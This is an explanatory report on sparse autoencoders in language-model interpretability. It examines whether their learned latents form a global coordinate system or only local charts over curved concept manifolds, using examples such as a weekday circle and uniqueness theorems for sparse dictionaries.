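# Do sparse autoencoder features give a global coordinate system for a model's representations, or only local charts?

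## Activations, sparse autoencoders and manifolds

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each signal as a sum of a few fixed vectors from a large learned collection. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internals produce its outputs. Researchers who use it hope that each vector will stand for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or legal boilerplate. A growing number of reports that language models arrange some concepts along curves and curved surfaces complicates this goal. A few vectors might serve as coordinates for a whole curved surface, or different vectors might each cover one patch of it, like the pages of a road atlas. Researchers need to know which is the case if they want to treat the vectors as the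 basic units of a model's representations.

### Directions and superposition

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one) in the input. An activation with d numbers is a point, or equally a vector, in a space of d dimensions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model in which d was 512.

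Locating a point in such a space requires a basis, a set of d vectors that can be scaled and added to make any vector in the space in exactly one way. The scaling factors are the point's coordinates. The layer's neurons, meaning the single entries of the list, already provide a basis, but it is hard for people to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In some parts of a network, there is no reason to prefer the given axes at all. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this with word embeddings, the vectors in which a model stores its vocabulary. Applying any invertible linear map to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that come next gives the same model with different axes.

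Researchers look for meaningful directions, whether or not these line up with neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. If a feature has a direction, its presence at strength s adds s times a fixed vector to the activation, and when several features are present, their vectors add. The standard example is word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

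A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model could plausibly use many more features than that. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. In the simplest case, it stores two features in one dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. Either feature can appear alone, but if both are present, they cancel to zero.

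Elhage and colleagues found that larger cases arise when small networks are trained to compress artificial features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. In a two-dimensional layer, a network given five features of unequal importance, all often active, kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the five features were equally important and each was active on only 5% of inputs, the network kept all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon.

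In the pentagon, the five feature directions have length 1 and point at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The reading for each feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, so the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Features 2 and 5 appear weakly active although they are absent, which is called interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1, at 0.69, which can be rescaled to 1. The trained networks did much the same thing with a slight negative bias.

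When features 1 and 3 are active together, their directions add up to (0.19, 0.59), a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly in feature 2's direction. The same procedure then returns only feature 2. Superposition therefore works only while such coincidences are rare. If the features activate independently, each on 5% of inputs, a given pair is active together on one input in 400, which makes the error tolerable.

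It is less certain that superposition carries over from toy networks to large models than the frequent use of the term suggests. Elhage and colleagues were unsure what to generalise from their toy networks. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are weak evidence for it, because such neurons can arise even when there are no more features than neurons.

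### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose that activations really are sums of a few directions out of many. One can then try to recover the directions from the activations alone. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, identify this task with sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists had applied to natural images in the 1990s. The dictionary is the full set of directions. It is overcomplete when it contains more directions than the space has dimensions. (Some papers write "overcomplete basis", which is a contradiction if one takes "basis" strictly.)

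An overcomplete dictionary lacks the uniqueness that makes a basis a coordinate system. For example, the vector (0.19, 0.59) from the pentagon is direction 1 plus direction 3, but it is also 0.62 times direction 2, and infinitely many other combinations produce it. Dictionary learning chooses among them by preferring sparse combinations, which use few directions.

A sparse autoencoder carries this out with two simple layers. For an activation x it computes

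z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed vector b, multiplies by a matrix W, adds a vector c, and replaces every negative entry with zero (this last operation is the ReLU). The result z is the code, a list of n numbers, none of them negative and most of them zero. Each of the n units is a latent, and it is active when its number is above zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's number by that latent's decoder direction dᵢ and adds everything up to give the reconstruction x̂. The decoder directions d₁ to dₙ are the autoencoder's dictionary. In the classical form, training adjusts W, b, c and all the directions to make the following quantity small on average:

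loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the code's entries. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a sparser code. Researchers usually hold the decoder directions at length 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the autoencoder could shrink every entry of the code and lengthen every direction to match, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

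Because the code is never negative, a latent can push the reconstruction along its direction but not the opposite way, which requires one or more other latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the possible sums form a cone.

Classical dictionary learning runs a new search for the best code for each data point. A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes the code in a single pass, which makes the method practical at large scale. Bricken and colleagues also favored a weak encoder because a stronger search might recover structure that the language model itself cannot access. They trained on 8 billion activations and focused mostly on a dictionary of 4,096 directions for a 512-dimensional space. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used up to 16 million latents on activations from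 GPT-4.

There is some evidence that the method can work when its assumptions hold. In a comment published alongside *Toy Models of Superposition*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge report that they made synthetic data from sparse combinations of known directions, and that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered directions almost identical to the true ones. The pentagon shows that an autoencoder can still use the wrong latents on synthetic data. Latents 1 and 3 together reconstruct the activation (0.19, 0.59) perfectly, and so does latent 2 alone, but the penalty is 2λ for the pair and only 0.62λ for latent 2. An autoencoder with the pentagon as its dictionary therefore gets a lower loss by using latent 2, even on the rare input where the network had stored features 1 and 3.

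Several variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity, and their names recur throughout the literature:

- L1 autoencoders use the penalty above, which has the side effect of shrinking every active latent towards zero.
- TopK autoencoders, which Gao and colleagues brought to large language models, keep the k largest latents for each activation, set the rest to zero and drop the penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the limit to a whole batch of activations at once, so that an activation with little in it can use few latents and leave more for the others.
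- JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent, pass on values above it unchanged and set everything below it to zero.
- Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian dolls, combine a limit on active latents with nested dictionaries, so that the first latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on.

None of these losses contains a term for meaning. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an autoencoder with unlimited latents, only one active at a time, could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its directions densely through the space, but nobody would learn anything from it. Very different dictionaries can therefore have a low loss, and some of them are useless.

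This report therefore uses "latent" for a unit of the autoencoder and "feature" for a property that the model itself represents, whether or not any latent matches it. Much of the literature, including Bricken and colleagues, uses "feature" for both, so their claims about learned "features" are claims about latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy model with known features to show that a latent's activation can differ from the strength of its feature. When the first feature was present alone at strength 1.00, its latent also activated at 1.00. When a second feature was present too, the first feature stayed at 1.00, but its latent's activation fell to 0.67.

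### Manifolds, charts and atlases

A manifold is a space that looks flat at close range, however much it bends as a whole. The Earth's surface, for example, curves too little across a football pitch to matter, but airlines have to account for the curvature when they plan long routes.

Two different numbers describe the size of a manifold, and it is easy to mix them up. The intrinsic dimension is how many numbers it takes to fix a position on it. The embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. For a circle the first is one and the second is two. Suppose that a model placed the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. A single angle would then identify the day: 0° for Monday, about 51° for Tuesday, and so on. But no straight line contains the circle. In the flat plane around it, each day takes two numbers, (1, 0) for Monday and (0.62,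 0.78) for Tuesday. The activation space might have thousands of dimensions, and the circle would still occupy only two of them. A globe's surface has intrinsic dimension two and embedding dimension three, and a helix has one and three. (Bhalla and colleagues use "ambient dimension" now for the one and now for the other, so their paper takes some care to read.)

A chart is a flat map of part of a manifold. It matches a region of the manifold one-to-one with a region of flat space of the same intrinsic dimension, and the match is continuous in both directions. No single flat map can cover a whole sphere without a tear or a gap. An ordinary wall map of the world, for example, cuts the globe along a line through the Pacific, so neighbouring islands of Fiji can end up at opposite edges, and the Mercator version also leaves out the poles.

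Cartographers solve the problem with an atlas, and mathematicians took over the word: an atlas is a set of charts that together cover the manifold. For the globe two are enough. One map has the north pole at its centre and shows every point except the south pole. The other has the south pole at its centre and leaves out only the north pole. Most places appear on both, so one needs a rule for converting their coordinates on one map into their coordinates on the other. That rule is a transition map. If both maps use the projection known as stereographic, with the equator drawn as a circle of radius 1, the rule is short:

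(u, v) → (u, v) / (u² + v²)

A town at (2, 0) on the northern map is at (0.5, 0) on the southern map, and a town on the equator has the same coordinates on both.

The circle also needs more than one chart. An angle that runs from 0° to 360° jumps at the point where the ends meet, so one chart can cover every point except that one. A second chart, with angles from −180° to 180°, covers the missing point but has its own jump on the opposite side. The two charts agree on the upper half of the circle and differ by 360° on the lower half.

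The curved arrangements inside language models may or may not be manifolds in the strict sense. Bhalla and colleagues call their use of the word "partly convention" and "partly hope". They observe that activations appear to lie on curved, low-dimensional structures, and they assume the strict definition holds so that they can prove results.

### Where the question came from

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language article from an interpretability company, describes researchers' early expectation that each sparse autoencoder direction would represent a single concept, and that the size of the latent would give something like the concept's intensity or the model's confidence in it. In encouraging early results, Bricken and colleagues found latents for Arabic script and for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) that were far easier to interpret than the neurons.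 They declined to say whether the language model was in some deep sense composed of such units or the units were a convenient description after the fact.

Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 directions had one latent for base64. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three: one that activated more on letters, one that activated more on digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. The dictionary of 16,384 had still more. They conjectured that an ideal, very long list of features exists and that small dictionaries give a coarse summary of it. If so, latents should stop splitting once the dictionary is large enough.

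Near the end of the 2023 paper, though, they speculated that a feature might be a manifold rather than a single direction with a strength. Some manifolds have no unique description in terms of finitely many one-dimensional pieces, which could be why the latents kept splitting. An arc of a circle, for example, can always be cut into shorter arcs. The idea has gained more support since, as researchers have reported weekdays arranged in a circle and other curved representations in language models. The survey by Barez and colleagues now defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it, and leaves open whether that structure is a direction or a manifold.

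## What would count as global coordinates, and what as local charts

If a feature can be a manifold, it is no longer obvious what a coordinate system for activations would be. A researcher who says that an autoencoder's latents form a global one could mean any of four things:

1. The encoder gives a code for every activation.
2. Each concept uses the same few latents wherever it appears.
3. The dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its directions.
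4. Each latent keeps its meaning, and its effect on the model's output, in every context.

The claims are listed roughly from weak to strong. The first holds for every sparse autoencoder, so it can't be used to distinguish global coordinates from local charts. The others are hard to establish, and a dictionary can satisfy one of these claims while failing another.

### Four meanings of "global"

A code for every activation comes free with the arithmetic. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reduces the score of latent i to

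sᵢ(x) = wᵢ · x + cᵢ

where wᵢ is a row of the encoder matrix and cᵢ is a constant. Anyone can compute this for any vector at all, including vectors that the language model would never produce. ReLU or TopK then turns the scores into a code, with a fixed order to settle any ties in TopK. An autoencoder with random weights passes this test as easily as a trained one.

The claim is even compatible with a purely local description. K-means clustering sorts data points into k groups and replaces each point with the mean of its group. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) writes this as an autoencoder with one latent per group. Each latent is 1 inside its group and 0 outside, and its decoder vector is the group's mean. This autoencoder has one encoder and one dictionary for the whole space, but no two groups share a latent.

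A single dictionary is not evidence that a description is global. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen et al., 2026) divides activation space into regions and gives each region its own centre and its own few axes, which makes the description very local. It still writes the whole reconstruction as a single matrix product, with every centre and axis as a column of one large dictionary. The largest version has 32,000 regions with ten axes each, so its dictionary has 352,000 columns.

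The claim that each concept uses the same few latents has more content. Bhalla and colleagues state it for a concept whose activations form a manifold M with embedding dimension k. Leaving aside any constant offset, an autoencoder captures M at precision ε if there is one set S of at most k latents such that

‖x − (sum of zᵢ(x)dᵢ over the latents i in S)‖ ≤ ε for every x on M

The same S must be used for every point. If S could vary with x, any accurate autoencoder with few active latents would meet the condition. An autoencoder that meets the condition achieves compact capture of the manifold. The alternative is tiling, in which different latents respond to different parts of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this a local solution.

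Uniqueness is a property of the whole dictionary. If it held, two people who trained on the same activations would get the same directions, though possibly numbered differently. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition for something similar, based on the spark of a dictionary, which is the size of the smallest set of directions in which one is a linear combination of the others. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different codes that each use at most m latents. In the pentagon of the toy networks, no two directions are parallel but any three are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only codes with a single active latent. It therefore doesn't rule out the two codes for the activation (0.19, 0.59), one with latents 1 and 3 and the other with latent 2 alone.

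This condition makes the code unique for a given dictionary, but the dictionary itself is unique only under stronger assumptions. *Enforcing Orderedness* cites a proof that a TopK autoencoder with exact sparsity and no reconstruction error has unique latents up to order and scale, but trained autoencoders have reconstruction error. Bhalla and colleagues, for instance, accepted any autoencoder that explained more than 85% of the variance. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves uniqueness when features are so sparse that two almost never occur together and when no two feature directions have a positive dot product. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a positive dot product, so the theorem does not cover even that small example. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether autoencoders learn dictionaries that meet such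 conditions, and the usual encoder may be too simple to find the codes that the theorems describe.

The last claim, that a latent keeps its meaning and effect, depends on the model as well as the autoencoder. A latent always adds the same vector to the reconstruction, but its activation need not always mean the same thing, as *A is for Absorption* showed with a toy model. Its effect on the output can also vary, because the later layers of a language model are nonlinear. Adding the same vector to two model activations may change the output a lot in one case and hardly at all in the other.

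There is also some evidence that a dictionary fits some contexts better than others. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the latents of an optimal dictionary must meet. For example, no latent may be active only when some other latent is active. Trained autoencoders met these conditions on their training data and failed increasingly on datasets less like it, although the encoder still gave a code for every activation. The failures show that a dictionary close to optimal for one body of text need not be for another, but they don't show that any latent changed its meaning.

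*Semantic Sections* (Javidnia, 2026) proposes treating a feature as a family of vectors, one for each kind of context, instead of a single fixed vector. The feature also includes rules that convert each vector into its neighbours. The same concept could then persist across contexts even if no single latent did.

The weekday circle shows that a dictionary can be unique without achieving compact capture. Suppose b, the fixed vector in the decoder, is at the circle's centre, and the autoencoder has seven latents, only one of which may be active at a time. Reconstructing the week perfectly then requires one latent for each day, so the dictionary is unique up to order and scale. But compact capture fails because the week takes seven latents and the circle's embedding dimension is two.

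Now give the autoencoder only two latents, with perpendicular directions in the circle's plane:

z₁ = 1 + cos θ, z₂ = 1 + sin θ

The added 1s keep both numbers from going negative, and b, now (−1, −1), cancels them. The same two latents represent every day of the week, so this is compact capture. But the dictionary is not unique, because rotating both directions together by any angle gives another pair that works equally well.

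### What an autoencoder supplies

To see what kind of coordinates a ReLU autoencoder gives, put b back at the centre of the circle and use four latents, with decoder directions pointing east, north, west and south. Let each latent's score be the dot product of the activation with its direction. The codes for the first three days are then:

- Monday, at 0°: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- Tuesday, at 51°: (0.62, 0.78, 0, 0)
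- Wednesday, at 103°: (0, 0.97, 0.22, 0)

The reconstruction is exact. Between 0° and 90°, the east and north latents are active; between 90° and 180°, the north and west latents are active, and so on. Within each quarter, the code is an affine function of the activation, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

Budd and colleagues and *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) show that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders divide activation space into regions, one for each possible set of active latents, and that the code is an affine function of the activation within each region. A curved concept that passes through several regions has a different affine formula in each.

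With 512 latents of which four are active, as in one of the synthetic tests by Bhalla and colleagues, there can be up to 2.8 billion of these regions, one for each set of active latents. A k-means dictionary of 512 means distinguishes only 512 regions. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) explains that a clustering method has separate parameters for each region, whereas a sparse code reuses the same parameters in regions that are far apart.

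Whether the code is continuous at the edge of a region depends on the type of autoencoder. A ReLU latent's activation shrinks to zero before the latent turns off, so the code is continuous, but a TopK code can jump. Suppose only one of the four latents may be active. At 44° the east latent is active and the reconstruction is (0.72, 0), while at 46° the north latent is active and the reconstruction is (0, 0.72). The reconstruction has moved about thirty times as far as the input activation. JumpReLU codes also jump, because each latent goes straight from zero to its threshold.

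Budd and colleagues also show that a TopK encoder picks latents by something like distance. Treat the encoder row wᵢ as a point in activation space and give it a weight αᵢ = 2cᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖². The weighted squared distance from an activation x to that point is then

‖x − wᵢ‖² − αᵢ = ‖x‖² − 2(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Since ‖x‖² is the same for all latents, the k highest scores belong to the k points at the smallest weighted distance. One can therefore describe a TopK autoencoder as a set of directions or as a set of landmarks where the nearest k become active. Both descriptions are correct, and the architecture alone does not favour the global reading over the local one.

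A region with a fixed set of active latents resembles a chart, since it covers one patch of the space and has its own continuous coordinates. But it usually has more coordinates than a chart would. In the example, the region uses two numbers to give a position on a quarter of a circle, where one angle would be enough. Real autoencoders often have 64 or more latents active for a single token, although these have to cover every concept present. Budd and colleagues compare sparse autoencoders with the most accurate autoencoder that is affine on each region, which fits separate axes in every region and whose number of axes varies with the local intrinsic dimension.

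Regions also lack transition maps. The charts of an atlas overlap, but regions meet only at their edges, and each latent has a single scoring function for the whole space. The north latent equals sin θ both just before and just after 90°, so its value needs no conversion between regions. In the more accurate autoencoder that Budd and colleagues describe, by contrast, the third coordinate in one region is unrelated to the third coordinate in another.

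For comparison, Schonsheck, Chen and Lai (2019), in *Chart Auto-Encoders for Manifold Structured Data*, built a network with actual charts. It has several encoders, each with its own decoder, and a component that predicts which chart suits a given input. One can convert a position from one chart to another by decoding it with the first chart's decoder and encoding the result with the second chart's encoder. Two charts can represent the same point inconsistently.

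A single sparse autoencoder is therefore never literally an atlas. The way its latents divide up a concept can be local, though, and the usual training loss can favour fine divisions. For the circle of radius 1, the L1 penalty in units of λ averages 2 with the two-latent code, 4/π or about 1.27 with the four-latent code, and exactly 1 if every point has its own latent. All three reconstruct the circle perfectly. Dorrell studies the limit of very wide dictionaries and finds that each direction outward from b that contains data gets its own latent. The analysis assumes about N²/2 latents for N activations, which Dorrell calls unrealistic, but it gives a reason to expect that adding latents will move a dictionary away from compact capture.

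### Intrinsic and ambient coordinates

A chart of a circle can use only one number, such as the angle θ, so covering the whole circle takes at least two charts. With two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, we can describe the whole circle at once. The angle is an intrinsic coordinate, which fixes a position within the manifold itself, while the cosine and sine are ambient coordinates, which fix a position in the flat space around it. For the same reason, an autoencoder for a sphere needs either a third number or several charts, as Schonsheck and colleagues point out.

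Both solutions have drawbacks that appear when we take averages. Ambient coordinates have no seams, but most combinations of them correspond to no point on the manifold. Monday and Wednesday are at (1, 0) and (−0.22, 0.97), and their average, (0.39, 0.49), points towards Tuesday but lies at only 0.62 of the circle's radius, where there is no day. Every value of an intrinsic coordinate corresponds to a point on the manifold, but there is a seam somewhere, and averaging across it can give the wrong day. The intrinsic average of Monday (0°) and Wednesday (103°) is 51°, which is Tuesday, but the average of Sunday (309°) and Monday is 154°, which is Thursday.

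So the same weekday circle can have global ambient coordinates but only local intrinsic ones, and two researchers who give opposite answers may both be right. Compact capture is a claim about ambient coordinates. Someone disputing it would have to argue that the surrounding flat space changes with context. For example, the weekdays might form a circle in one plane when the text is a work calendar and in a different plane when it is a song lyric. Each plane would have its own cosine and sine, and no single pair of directions would cover both. Whether this happens in language models is an empirical question.

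The difference also affects what one can conclude from loops. In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026), Javidnia groups activations into clusters, gives each cluster its own axes, estimates how to convert between the axes of neighbouring clusters, and combines the conversions around a closed loop. If the combined conversion changes a vector, the clusters have holonomy, and Javidnia proves that no choice of axes within the clusters can then make all the conversions trivial. *Semantic Sections* adds that a chain of clusters without a loop is weak evidence, since one can always carry a vector along it.

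However, a surface with holonomy can still have global ambient coordinates. An arrow carried from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back up to the Pole, always kept flat on the ground and never turned, comes back rotated by 90°. Yet three coordinates, measured along the same three axes everywhere, still locate every town on the globe.

### What the three views predict

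There are three competing views of a model's activations. In the first, each activation is a sum of directions from one dictionary used across the whole space. In the second, each activation is a sum of points from several manifolds, each of which lies in its own fixed subspace. Bhalla and colleagues call this an additive mixture of manifolds. Its simplest case is a ray, which is a fixed direction at varying strength. In the third, there are only regions, each with its own local axes. Shafran and colleagues add that the individual axes within a region have no significance, because rotating them together fits the data equally well. They therefore treat the region's subspace as the unit of analysis.

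Five tests could help separate these views. Bhalla and colleagues devised the most direct one. They choose the n decoder directions that best account for a known manifold, keep only those latents' values, and measure how much of the manifold's variance the partial reconstruction explains. A figure close to 100% when n equals the embedding dimension indicates that the autoencoder captures the manifold compactly. Other researchers train several autoencoders on the same activations and compare them, check whether a latent means the same thing in new contexts, or carry vectors around loops. Researchers can also move an activation, either in a straight line along a decoder direction or along the curved manifold, and observe the model's output.

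Some of these results will be ambiguous because the first two tests measure an autoencoder, while the three views are about the language model. An autoencoder may tile a manifold even when the model represents it in one fixed plane. Failing either test is evidence against treating latents as coordinates, but it is consistent with both the second and third views. Deciding between those two requires testing whether the subspace itself stays the same across contexts.

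| Test | One dictionary of directions | Curved surfaces in fixed subspaces | Local descriptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from as few latents as the embedding dimension | Succeeds, because each dimension of the concept has its own latent | Can succeed, because the subspace exists, but an autoencoder may tile it instead | Fails for the whole concept and succeeds at most within one region |
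| Agreement between training runs | The same latents return, up to order and scale | Latents may differ, but the subspaces and the positions within them match | Only the subspaces of matching regions need to agree |
| Transfer of a latent's meaning across contexts | The meaning is the same everywhere | One latent's meaning may depend on the position on the surface, but the group's meaning carries over | The meaning carries over to nearby contexts and needs conversion beyond them |
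| Consistency around loops | Every vector comes back unchanged | Ambient coordinates come back unchanged, but axes that follow the surface may turn | Vectors can come back changed, and no choice of local axes removes the change |
| Moving along a direction or along the surface | A straight move strengthens or weakens one concept from any starting point | A long straight move leaves the surface, while a move along it changes the concept's value smoothly | A direction works near the region it came from, and a longer move has to switch regions |

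## The view that one dictionary of directions covers the whole space

Researchers designed sparse autoencoders around the idea that every activation is a sum of directions from one dictionary. Such a dictionary would be useful because someone who had worked out what a direction means in one context could rely on that meaning everywhere else. Defenders of the idea can cite experiments on language models and theorems about sparse codes. Other researchers agree that one set of directions covers the whole space but think the network's own neurons already provide it.

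### The linear representation hypothesis

In the usual formulation, from Elhage and colleagues, an activation is a sum over features, each with a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength sᵢ:

x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

Only the step from feature strengths to the activation has to be linear. For example, a network may need many nonlinear layers to detect sarcasm in a sentence, but it can still represent the result along a single direction.

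The superposition hypothesis adds that most strengths are zero and that n can exceed the number of dimensions. In their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues (2024) treat it as separate from the claim that features are directions. One can therefore accept that claim while denying that there are more features than dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues give some reasons to expect models to represent features as directions. A neuron in the next layer begins by taking a dot product, so it can read a feature's strength in one step if the feature has a direction. A layer that has learned to use the feature in one context will use it the same way in others, so the model needs less training data.

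Other codes are possible, but they are harder for later layers to decode. Suppose a network stores two numbers p and q, each between 0 and 1, in a single number by keeping the first decimal of p and writing the digits of q after it. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.52, it stores 0.352. Doubling that gives 0.704, which decodes to p = 0.7 and q = 0.04, so lengthening a vector doesn't necessarily strengthen the features it stores. To recover q, the next layer needs a function that repeatedly rises from 0 to 1 and drops back, which takes about twenty ReLU neurons, compared with one for a feature stored as a direction.

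The best-known attempt to make the hypothesis precise is *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* by Park, Choe and Veitch (2023). They noticed that researchers had used "linear" for several different claims: that a concept has a direction, that a linear function can detect it, and that adding a vector can change it. To connect these claims, they start from pairs of words that differ in one binary concept, such as "king" and "queen". A language model gives each word w an output vector u and makes the word's probability proportional to the exponential of x · u, where x is the final activation. Dividing one probability by the other gives

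log(P(queen) / P(king)) = x · (u_queen − u_king)

If the differences for all such pairs point the same way, gender has a direction, and a dot product with that direction also measures how strongly the model favors the female word. Park and colleagues tested 27 binary concepts in Llama 2 and found that the differences mostly pointed the same way.

Park and colleagues also found that, as with word embeddings, an invertible change of axes alters the angles between concepts but leaves every prediction the same. Whether two concepts are perpendicular therefore depends on how we measure angles. They chose a measure under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. Under that measure, the direction for detecting a concept is also the direction for changing it. This is good evidence that some directions hold across many words, but the study could not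 have found a circular representation because it covered only binary concepts in the final layer.

Engels and colleagues (2024) did find one, for the days of the week, and titled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, defended the hypothesis in a note of July 2024, *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?* He argued that linearity consists of two properties. Features that are present together add, and a more intense feature gives a proportionally longer vector. Neither property requires a feature to be one-dimensional. In symbols, the activation could be

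x = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ

where each pᵢ is a point on feature i's own shape. For an ordinary feature, the shape is a single point, so pᵢ is always the same vector. For the weekdays, pᵢ moves around a circle. Tuesday at strength 2 is then 2 × (0.62, 0.78), and the model can still add it to whatever else is in the sentence. Engels and colleagues later changed their title to say that not all features are *one-dimensionally* linear.

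Olah is right that a circle violates neither property, but his version of the hypothesis is much weaker than the one people usually have in mind when they read an autoencoder's latents as features. A latent has one decoder direction, and the two properties don't imply that one direction is enough for a feature, or that the two axes of the weekday plane are more than a convenient choice. Olah's version is even compatible with the view that concepts are curved surfaces in fixed subspaces. The claim that a dictionary of directions gives the model's own units depends on the narrow version, in which each feature is one-dimensional.

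### What the uniqueness theorems require

Even if the narrow version is true, it is not obvious that anyone could recover the directions, because an overcomplete dictionary allows infinitely many codes for the same activation. The mathematical case rests on theorems showing that sparsity can remove this ambiguity.

Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, assume that the dictionary is known and show that the sparsest code is unique under the spark condition from the previous section, which requires that no 2m directions be linearly dependent, where m is the number of active directions. Randomly chosen directions in a 512-dimensional space satisfy this condition for codes with up to 256 active directions, however large the dictionary.

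The spark condition does not give a practical way to find the code. For that, Donoho and Elad use the largest dot product, ignoring sign, between any two of the directions, which all have length 1. Call it μ. Choosing the exact code with the smallest L1 norm is guaranteed to find the sparsest one if

m < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the size Bricken and colleagues focused on, μ is at least about 0.041 however the directions are arranged. The guarantee then covers at most 12 active latents, while real autoencoders often use 64 or more. If the dictionary also contains seven latents spaced evenly around a weekday circle, neighbouring ones have a dot product of 0.62, and the guarantee covers only one active latent. This is a worst-case bound, and L1 methods often succeed well beyond it, but it does not help prove that the latents are the right ones.

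In practice the dictionary is also unknown. *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2015) shows that, under stronger conditions, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly with equally sparse codes must be the true one, up to the order and scale of its directions.

Suppose, for example, that two directions are active at a time. Activations that use directions 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and activations that use directions 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along direction 1. Each direction is therefore determined by the different directions that are active with it.

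The original argument needs samples from every possible combination. With 4,096 directions and ten active at a time, there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ combinations, while Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations. Garfinkle and Hillar (2019) later showed that far fewer combinations can be enough, and that small errors in the data then cause only small errors in the directions. So the size of that number does not sink the argument. Continuous concepts cause more trouble:

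| Condition | Unrelated one-dimensional features | The weekday circle |
|---|---|---|
| Few directions are active at once | Plausible, since most features are absent from any one text | Holds if two axes describe the whole circle |
| No 2m directions are dependent | Holds for almost any choice of directions, if 2m is no more than the number of dimensions | Fails for m of 2 or more once three latents lie in the circle's plane |
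| Each direction appears in varied combinations | Plausible | Fails for the two axes, which are active together almost everywhere on the circle |
| Reconstruction is exact, or nearly so | Only approximate in trained autoencoders | Only approximate in trained autoencoders |

The failure of varied combinations is the more basic of the two. We can still use the planes argument to locate the weekday plane, because the weekdays occur alongside many other features, but we cannot use it to locate two axes inside the plane, because one almost never appears in the data without the other. A theorem of this kind can therefore support the claim that a continuous concept has a unique subspace, while leaving the directions within that subspace arbitrary.

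All these results, and the recent uniqueness proofs for autoencoders, also assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, so they cannot be evidence that a language model's activations have that structure.

### What canonical units would need

Uniqueness alone would not make the latents a good list of a model's features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it meets three conditions:

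- It is unique, so that there are no rival versions of the list.
- It is complete, so that no feature is missing.
- It is atomic, so that no unit divides into smaller ones.

A procedure called stitching tests completeness by moving a latent from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carried information the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller autoencoder already had the information and now counts it twice.

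"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares autoencoders of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Adding a latent from the 1,536-latent autoencoder to the 768-latent one tended to improve the reconstruction if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction already there. The smaller autoencoder had therefore missed some features altogether, as well as describing others too coarsely.

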